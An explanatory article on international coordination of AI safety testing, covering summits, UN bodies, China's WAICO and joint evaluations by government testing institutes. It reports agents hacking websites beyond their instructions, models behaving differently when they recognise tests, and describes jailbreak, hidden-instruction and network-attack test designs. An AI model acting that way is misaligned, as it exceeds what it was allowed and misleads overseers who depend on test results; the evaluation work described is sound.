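# International coordination on AI safety standards: the role of the United Nations and the place of China

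## What is being coordinated, and who sits in which forum

International coordination on AI safety standards is the effort by governments to agree on how to test the most capable AI systems for dangerous abilities, and on which results count as safe enough. It took shape in 2023 and now takes place through summits of leaders and ministers, a network of government testing institutes, the United Nations, the older organizations that write technical standards for industry, and direct talks between Washington and Beijing. No single body directs it. China belongs to some of these forums but not others, and has founded its own in Shanghai.

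China's participation matters because few countries build advanced AI systems. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A testing agreement without the United States and China would cover very few advanced models, even if the other 191 UN members all joined.

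### Frontier models and why their risks cross borders

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition is relative, so a frontier model from 2024 is unremarkable now. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and act as an agent, a program that carries out long tasks on a computer or the internet with little supervision. A regulator therefore cannot judge a model's dangers from the purpose a company sells it for, and needs an evaluation, which is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

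How a company releases a model also affects who can test it. The leading American developers mostly keep their strongest models on their own servers and sell access, so they can watch for misuse and cut off customers. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A government institute can test such a model without asking permission, but nobody can recall the model if the test goes badly.

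Chinese models trail American ones by months rather than years on most measurements. In May, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks, against 65 for the best American one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The gap can look much smaller on a single public benchmark. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of only 3% on LiveBench, as Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported.

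The dangers that concern both governments cross borders. A criminal in one country could use a model built in a second to attack a hospital network in a third. A model that coached someone through making a pathogen would endanger people far from both the user and the developer, because infections spread. Agents can also act outside their instructions. The American company OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the article, said that if such agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was underway.

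### What "safety standard" can mean

People use "safety standard" to mean at least four things: a political declaration, a test method, a pass mark, and a binding rule with inspection. Governments can agree on one and still disagree sharply on the others, so it helps to keep a single test in mind.

In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated corporate network named "The Last Ones". The testers gave the model a foothold in the network and had it attempt a 32-step attack across four subnets and about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model had ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary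 Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the most capable of them had completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten.

In a political declaration, governments would state that models able to attack computer networks are a shared danger and that developers ought to test for this ability before release. This has some value because it puts the danger on the agenda, and rivals can sign it without giving up much. But it doesn't specify which network to use in the test, how long the model gets, or what anyone should do about the result.

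A test method settles the first two of those questions. It fixes the layout of the network, the starting point, the token limit, the number of attempts and the scoring, so that two laboratories can get comparable numbers from the same model. Small choices in the method can change what the test measures. UK AISI and CAISI wanted to measure maximum ability, so they switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which make the public versions refuse many such requests. A laboratory that left the safeguards on would have measured the model's willingness to help, which is also worth knowing but is a different quantity. The simulated network is also limited, because nobody defends it, tripping an alarm has no consequences for the model, and its builders put in a route for the attacker to find. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

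A common testing regime, in which several states test models by the same methods and accept each other's results, needs agreement at this level but not on what to do with the results.

That further agreement requires a pass mark, the line between an acceptable result and an unacceptable one. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business systems when someone directs it to and gives it initial access, but they set no pass mark. On the same ten attempts, Kimi K3 would fail a rule that no model may complete the attack even once, but pass a rule that the average must stay below step 20. The result can also change with the test. Kimi K3 would pass a "not even once" rule for the most severe outcome on ExploitBench, a set of 41 software flaws in the engine that powers the Chrome browser, because it never reached the point where an attacker can run any code on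 the target. More testing would not decide between these rules, because the choice depends on how much risk a society will accept, and two governments could share every measurement and still draw the line in different places.

A binding rule with inspection would require the developer to run the test, forbid release if the result crossed a set limit, and give someone other than the developer the power to check. This checking is called verification, and it means establishing, without relying on trust, that a state or company keeps its commitment. The timing alone shows how far the Kimi K3 test was from such a rule. Moonshot released the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27, and the two institutes published their findings on July 23. An inspector with the power to stop the release would have needed the model well before July 16, from a company under another government's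 jurisdiction.

The United States has not imposed such a rule on its own companies either. According to Tanner and colleagues, a June 2026 executive order invites developers to give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release and expressly rules out any mandatory license. The order does not directly mention testing.

These distinctions also help in reading diplomatic statements. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the United States and China to exchange "best practices" for evaluating advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The two remarks, both in The Straits Times, are compatible because Bessent was talking about test methods and Chan about binding rules.

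### Which agreements bind a state

The legal form of an agreement is a separate question from its content. Four forms recur in AI diplomacy.

A summit declaration is a text that leaders or ministers endorse at the end of a meeting. It creates no legal obligation. A government that ignores it risks embarrassment at most, and the next government can drop it without notice. One example is the declaration behind Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues describe the declaration as nonbinding.

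All 193 UN member states have a vote in the General Assembly, which gives its resolutions weight, but the UN Charter lets it only recommend action to states, while the Security Council can issue binding decisions. Within the UN, the Assembly can create a body, give it a mandate and pay for it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting open to every member state, exists because of such a resolution, and a new Secretary-General cannot abolish it alone, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out. Chatham House also says that the approach to emerge from the Dialogue cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. Tanner and colleagues report that participants at a Brookings discussion in July noted that the Dialogue currently has authority to meet only once more.

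A technical standard is a document that specifies how to do something, such as measure a property or document a system. The best-known international publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies. Their standards are voluntary, but can gain force when a law refers to them or a buyer writes them into a contract. World Trade Organization rules also require member states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The European Union has gone furthest in giving AI standards legal weight. Under its AI Act, a company that follows a European standard formally listed by the European Commission is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement.

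A treaty binds only the states that join it, and joining usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty, which signals that it intends to join and obliges it not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. It then ratifies, accepting its obligations once enough states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. The agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China proposed and hosts, is a treaty (Stan 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Twenty-nine countries signed it on July 16, 2026. China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

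Legal form alone is a poor basis for ranking agreements. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists WAICO's aims as promoting cooperation and making AI beneficial, safe and fair. None of these aims requires a member to test a model in a simulated network attack. A voluntary technical standard could specify that test, including the token limit. Such a standard would change laboratory practice more than the WAICO treaty, even though its legal form is weaker.

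### The forums and their members

As of early December 2026, the two countries' places in the main forums were as follows.

| Forum | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee on AI (SC 42) | Since 2017 | Member | Member |
| Bletchley Park summit | November 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit | May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| International network of government testing institutes (the Network) | Since November 2024 | Member | Absent |
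| Paris summit | February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Pax Silica | Since December 2025 | Founder | Absent |
| New Delhi summit | February 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| G7 summit, Évian | June 2026 | Member | Absent |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026; next session May 2027 | Took part | Took part |
| UN scientific panel on AI | First report July 2026 | No state members (40 individual experts) | No state members (40 individual experts) |
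| WAICO | Agreement signed July 2026 | Absent | Founder |
| US–China channel for AI incidents, with a regular dialogue | Agreed September 2026 | Party | Party |

The two governments meet in many forums, but mainly to issue declarations, hold discussions or draft texts. The Network is the forum whose members test the same models together, and China is not a member. At the summits, the two governments have not moved steadily toward or away from agreement. Both signed in 2023 and 2026, but only one signed in 2024 and only one in 2025.

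"Took part" and "absent" each cover a range of attitudes. Tanner and colleagues record that the United States attended the Global Dialogue in Geneva at working level, where a senior adviser from the White House science office delivered its remarks. By China's account, the United States is choosing to stay out of WAICO. The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, publicly called on the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. Other states have not had to pick a side, such as Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica after its Washington summit in late June and signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on July 16.

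## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Four AI summits took place between November 2023 and February 2026, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. They have no permanent secretariat or membership. The host government decides whom to invite and what to discuss, and each summit ends with one or more nonbinding texts. At the first two, a smaller group of governments also agreed to narrower texts on testing, so a country can appear on one text from a summit but not another. In the table, "yes" means the government's name is on the text.

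| Text | Who joined | China | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, November 2023 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
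| Paris statement, February 2025 | More than 60 countries and organizations | Yes | No | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Bletchley Park and the argument over inviting China

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit to deal with the dangers of frontier models. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from such models and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that companies building unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including testing. The governments themselves resolved to develop evaluation metrics and testing tools, with each country free to take its own approach, but they named no test, set no deadline and took on no duty to share results. The UK government's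 *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) ends with a list of countries that includes China, the United States and the United Kingdom. The list is headed "The countries represented were", so strictly speaking it records attendance rather than signatures.

Sunak's invitation to China caused a dispute within his own party. In September 2023, British newspapers reported the arrest of a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. He denied it, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2025. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him shortly before the summit asking him to withdraw the invitation. She argued that the Chinese government treats AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and that Britain should work with its allies instead.

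The government defended China's invitation on practical grounds. James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, argued that Britain could not keep its own public safe from AI if it shut out one of the leading AI nations. Sunak said in a speech a week before the summit that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. Neither man claimed that Beijing was trustworthy, only that the risks would reach Britain whether or not China attended. That is a good argument for talking to China, but it doesn't settle how much to share with it.

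In practice the British government split the programme. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and joined the declaration. On the second day, leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, none of them Chinese, and agreed a separate text on testing, to which China was not a party. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that someone other than the developer tests frontier models built in their countries, before and after release. They planned to share the results, as far as was safe, with other countries where the models would be used. They also planned to work with governments "with aligned interests" towards shared testing methods and, "in due course", shared standards.

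This early outline of a common testing regime left out China, although China joined the declaration at the same two-day summit.

### Seoul: testing guidelines and a promise of thresholds

The leaders' declaration from Seoul, published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), names the same ten countries and the EU that had agreed the testing statement at Bletchley Park. China was absent from the declaration, as it had been from the testing statement. In an annex, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same leaders acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement and affirmed the importance of cooperating on safety science. The Network of government testing institutes followed six months later.

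Ministers from a larger group met the next day. China took part in these discussions but did not sign the resulting statement, according to the consultancy Access Partnership. China may have objected to testing, but its absence from the list of signatories is weak evidence of that, because Brazil and Ireland were also on the Bletchley list and are also missing from this one.

The ministers' agreement at the AI Seoul Summit was more specific than anything in the other summits' main declarations. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) describes two kinds of ability that could make a model severely dangerous: giving meaningful help to non-state actors who want chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. Ministers planned to share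 evaluation datasets through their safety institutes "as appropriate" and to collaborate on testing guidelines. They also wanted testing methods to account for different languages and cultures, which matters because a model can refuse a dangerous request in English and comply in another language.

The ministers also went beyond test methods and planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Such a threshold is close to a pass mark, and agreeing on a shared one would have been a large step. The British hosts presented the plan as a main result of the summit in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, with 27 nations as the headline figure.

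Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains a threshold. The ministers had promised only an "ambition of developing proposals", so no government broke a commitment when the Paris deadline passed. The companies set thresholds instead.

### What the companies promised

On the first day in Seoul, the UK government announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from Abu Dhabi, and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI.

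Four more companies joined later. The British government added new names to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on February 7, 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that the update added the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax, whose backers include Alibaba and Tencent. Three of the 20 companies were now Chinese. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose models American government testers examined in 2026, had not joined.

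Each company promised to publish a framework explaining how it would assess severe risks from its models, at what point a risk would become intolerable, and what it would do to stay below that point. If nothing could keep the risk below that point, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". But each company chooses its own thresholds, judges its own results and can rewrite its framework later. The companies also agreed to consider results from outside testers, including their home governments. For Zhipu AI that government is China's, so the commitments gave no foreign institute a claim to test its models.

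METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tracked which companies had published a framework. Its March 2025 list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included 11. None of the three Chinese signatories was among them, nor were Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Nvidia or the Technology Innovation Institute. METR's later *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12. The Chinese companies' record in March 2025 was poor, but Western companies had missed the deadline too, and the British and South Korean governments could not penalise any of them.

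### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, less about testing

France changed the name from the AI Safety Summit, used in 2023, to the AI Action Summit, and jobs, energy use and access for poorer countries took up much of the agenda. In the main statement, signatories commended the work on safety at Bletchley Park and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments made there, but added no plan for testing. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories, including China but not the United States or the United Kingdom.

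Britain and the United States refused to sign for largely different reasons. Britain found the statement too weak in places. A government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned other governments against excessive regulation and partnerships with authoritarian states. In Seoul nine months earlier, under the previous administration, the United States had joined every government text on testing. The change of administration therefore explains the American position in Paris better than the statement's wording does.

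China's signature in Paris is not evidence of a willingness to test jointly either, because the statement didn't ask for any testing.

All three governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. The number of endorsers varies by date. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organizations when India announced the text. The full list, which an Indian embassy published with the declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026), has 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. By any of these counts, the New Delhi declaration has roughly three times as many endorsers as the Bletchley Declaration.

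It also contains much less on coordinating AI safety standards, and the words "safety", "risk" and "testing" do not appear in it. In the passage on secure and trusted AI, governments recognized the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that leave room for innovation. The closest thing to a testing commitment is the Trusted AI Commons, a platform that gathers tools, benchmarks and best practices for anyone to use. The platform and its guidance note are both voluntary and non-binding. A small country might find the collection useful for checking a chatbot before introducing it in schools, but the governments did not agree to use it to run the same tests or to share their results.

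The United States rejoined the signatories at New Delhi, but the text was weaker on testing than the Seoul statement it had joined in 2024, so the summit should not be read as a recovery from Paris. Across the four summits, agreements with broader membership have tended to be less specific, and the groups without China made the most detailed promises. Four meetings with four different hosts cannot show that China's presence was the cause. India and France had their own reasons for an agenda about development and investment, and the American government's views had changed by the time they hosted.

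### The International AI Safety Report

The countries at Bletchley Park agreed to support an independent report on the state of the science, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The report, chaired by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has lasted better than the declarations. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025, and the second in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

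Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. The British AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat. Governments nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback on a draft but has no veto. The writers have full discretion over the content, make no policy recommendations and do not speak for any government. This arrangement lets each government point out errors without having to agree to the conclusions, which probably makes it easier for rival governments to take part.

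China nominated a panel member. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, were among the senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, was in the writing group. The panel's list includes 29 countries, the EU, the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies) and the UN. It includes every country from the original Bletchley list except the United States.

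The 2025 edition named the US Department of Commerce. For 2026 the American government commented on drafts but, as Bengio confirmed, declined to back the final version. It did not explain why. The loss of American backing was more political than scientific, because many of the writers and advisers work at American universities, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the text. The Chinese government took part, but no company from mainland China is among the industry reviewers, so the developers of the leading Chinese models did not formally review the report.

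Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap": pre-release test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be once released. They give several causes. Test conditions differ from real use, as in the Kimi K3 test, where the network was undefended. A benchmark no longer distinguishes between models once many of them score near the maximum. Models have also become more likely to recognize tests and behave differently during them, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

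Some of the findings bear on whether one state could accept another's test results. In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for ways to make a model misbehave. Bengio and colleagues cite research that questions whether this gives reproducible results, since the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. A Chinese and an American team could examine the same model in good faith and disagree. Bengio and colleagues also caution that a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or limited access. Governments that agreed to accept each other's findings of low risk would have to specify the effort and access behind those findings, as well as the test.

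Tests before release can still change what companies do, even when the results are uncertain. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But Bengio and colleagues found no established way for anyone to validate a developer's decision, before release, that a risk is acceptable. The Seoul thresholds might have helped to fill that gap. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government hosted the New Delhi summit, praised "dangerous capability thresholds" and model evaluations in his foreword to the report, but the declaration his government put forward two weeks later mentions neither.

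The writers narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to avoid duplicating the UN's new scientific panel.

### Summits on military AI, and what comes next

A parallel series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers weapons and command systems, which the other summits largely leave aside. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China both joined a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", which included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but China did not. The latest text, from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, is also nonbinding. It affirms human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and calls for risk assessments and robust testing. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it.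 The United States and China, which had both joined the vaguer 2023 call, were not among them, although both endorsed the declaration in New Delhi two weeks later.

Switzerland is due to host the next general AI summit, in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028, according to The National.

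## The network of government testing institutes, which China has not joined

The network of government testing institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. India, which announced its own institute in January 2025, is not a member either, so a country's absence does not show that the members excluded it.

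The American institute founded the Network and was its first chair. The United States also committed $11 million, but $3.8 million of that was to come through its foreign aid agency, which the Trump administration had largely dismantled by mid-2025, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) noted in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

### Why "safety" left the name

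The members met in San Diego in early December 2025, alongside the research conference NeurIPS, and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Politics probably played a part in the renaming too. The British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their own names earlier that year, and the new American administration preferred to talk about opportunity.

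Members still give different reasons for taking part. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke of building public trust so that people adopt the technology. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, published *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), which lists CAISI's aims in the Network as technical practices that promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". That last aim would be hard to reconcile with a seat for China, whatever the other nine members think.

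The new name changed the work less than one might expect, because the institutes had used their joint exercises from the start to learn how to test models and had treated the models' scores as a by-product.

### The pilot: one model, three institutes, different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to find out whether three laboratories could run the same test and get the same score. The public benchmarks they used were probably too easy to distinguish between strong models, but that didn't matter for this purpose.

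At first, the three institutes got different results when they tested the model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that their results still differed by more than five percentage points. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together, and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they set on the length of its reasoning.

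The institutes deliberately varied the prompts on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test. Some of its questions have no answer in the passage, and a model that makes one up loses marks. The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes.

| Institute | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD 2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
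| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

The American and British scores on SQuAD 2.0 differed by more than nine points because the Americans had spent extra time improving their prompt, while the British used plain instructions. The American score therefore measured what the model could do with expert help. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed the American test and failed the British one.

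### How far apart two scores must be

Institutes can also get different scores by chance. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks. Those tasks are a sample of all the tasks an institute might have set, and a different hundred would have given a somewhat different score. The standard error, which estimates the size of this variation, is √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 9 points, so the model's true success rate plausibly lies between 21% and 39%.

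Suppose a second institute tests the model on its own independent sample of 100 tasks. Both scores contain sampling error, and the standard error of the difference is √(4.6² + 4.6²), or about 6.5 points. The scores must differ by about 13 points before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could explain a score of 40% from the second institute, but if it reports 45%, the institutes should look for another cause, such as a bug, a different prompt or a different version of the model.

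Adding tasks reduces the margin of error slowly. Cutting it from 9 points to 3 on a score of 30% takes about 900 tasks. Having both institutes use the same tasks requires less testing, because much of the sampling error then cancels out and a smaller gap becomes informative. In the pilot, Singapore's first GSM8K score was 6.5 points below the American one on the same questions. If the institutes had used independent samples of 100 questions each, a gap of up to about 7 points could have been due to chance at scores this high, and the teams might never have looked for the bug.

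### Ten languages

The American institute had also run a multilingual benchmark in the pilot, on which Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a paper for the Paris summit. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), lists every member except the United States as a participant.

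The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2, and reported the scores under the labels A and B. They started with 699 English prompts: 251 attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards ("jailbreaks"), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Members translated these, fully or in part, into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts. Singapore then ran the tests in all ten languages on one software platform. A third model and people at the institutes both judged whether each answer was acceptable, and the human verdict counted when they disagreed.

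On average, 85.1% of Model A's answers and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable. Most languages scored slightly below English, and all came within roughly 10 to 15% of it. The models were weakest on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one of them responded acceptably to only about half. On privacy, however, English scored about 8% below the best other language for Model A and about 14% below for Model B. Testing only in English would have missed the jailbreak problem and overestimated the privacy problem.

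The judge model's reliability also depended on the language. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. It often wrongly accepted answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt was about running a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The answer explained what the test would need and recommended talking to a lawyer. The judge model accepted this, but the human grader did not, because the detail amounted to help.

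Human graders judged answers in their own national context. The Canadian institute prepared the Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong, but graded the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, a prompt about T.S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" could no longer test respect for copyright, because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired in 2016. One state could hardly accept another's verdict on such a prompt without accepting its copyright law. Tests of whether a model can break into a simulated network are less affected by these national differences.

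Two of the ten languages were Chinese, though no institute from China took part. Australia and Japan ran their own tests in Mandarin and Japanese, respectively, with slight changes to the computing setup. Researchers from five outside organizations contributed to Australia's work, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The Network can therefore test models in Chinese languages without China's participation, but Vij and colleagues caution that most languages had few graders and little cross-checking.

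### Agents

The third exercise moved from testing conversation to testing agents. The Japan AI Safety Institute says in a notice on its website, *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise*, that ten countries took part. The report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), lists nine participants. The United States is again not among them, although the institutes used American government code for one of the benchmarks.

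Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The agents received 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools for jobs such as sending email or reading files. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group contained innocent requests that were easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of messages when one contained a password.

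Two models, again anonymous, were tested as agents. Model A passed about 46% of the tasks on average across the languages, and Model B about 23%. Even the worst category of conversational prompts in the earlier exercise had better results than the best category in this one. The models and tasks differed, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is large enough to suggest that good behaviour in conversation carries over poorly to agents.

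The pass rate is hard to interpret because the agent passed harmful requests by refusing them and innocent ones by completing them safely. An agent could therefore fail innocent tasks because it was incompetent rather than dangerous, and about 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed for technical reasons. The French institute recommended scoring each situation separately.

The Farsi results show that incompetence can also look like safety. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian graders attributed this to the models' weak Farsi, since the agents often started the harmful task but then failed to use the tools correctly. The graders expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

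Model A's overall pass rate was 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi. The gap is just under 10 points, and with independent samples of 156 tasks it would need to be about 11 to be distinguishable from chance. That threshold is a rough guide, because the Farsi tasks are translations of the English ones and so the samples are not independent. Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and they too relied more on patterns of behaviour than on small differences in score.

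Grading was harder than in the second exercise. The two judge models' grades differed from human grades on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Human graders also disagreed with each other. Some thought it was acceptable to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name, and others might not. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily marked cases as impossible to assess.

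### Hacking tests and their settings

The British institute led a separate set of cybersecurity tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia, using two open-weight models called E and F. These tests came closest to a controlled experiment on testing methods. The tasks came from two benchmarks based on "capture the flag" contests, in which an attacker proves success by finding a hidden string of text. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 easier ones.

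All three institutes began from the same baseline: ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, two main tools for running code, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. They then changed one setting at a time, except that they compared prompts at a temperature of 1.0.

| Setting changed | Values tried | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E got worse at high values; Model F changed little |
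| Token limit | 2.5 million and 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off |
| Prompt | Baseline and two variants | No significant effect |
| Tools | Python or bash removed | No significant effect |

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. In the baseline for the prompt comparison, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode and 10.5% of its attempts on Cybench. Saying that a model "solves two thirds of hacking tasks" therefore means little without naming the benchmark.

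Identical settings, such as temperature, may not make for a fair comparison between models. On Intercode, raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 more than doubled the number of different actions Model E tried, but cut its average score by about 39%. Model F held steady, probably because other settings already limited how much its choices could vary. Seah and colleagues attribute the decline to Model F in their closing list of findings, but their detailed results show it in Model E. They recommend a quick trial to find good settings for each model before the full test.

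The two models also failed differently. Model E ran into the token limit on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped because the model was mostly repeating itself. Model F tended to end its attempts early. More capable models could make better use of a higher limit, so the finding doesn't justify low limits in general.

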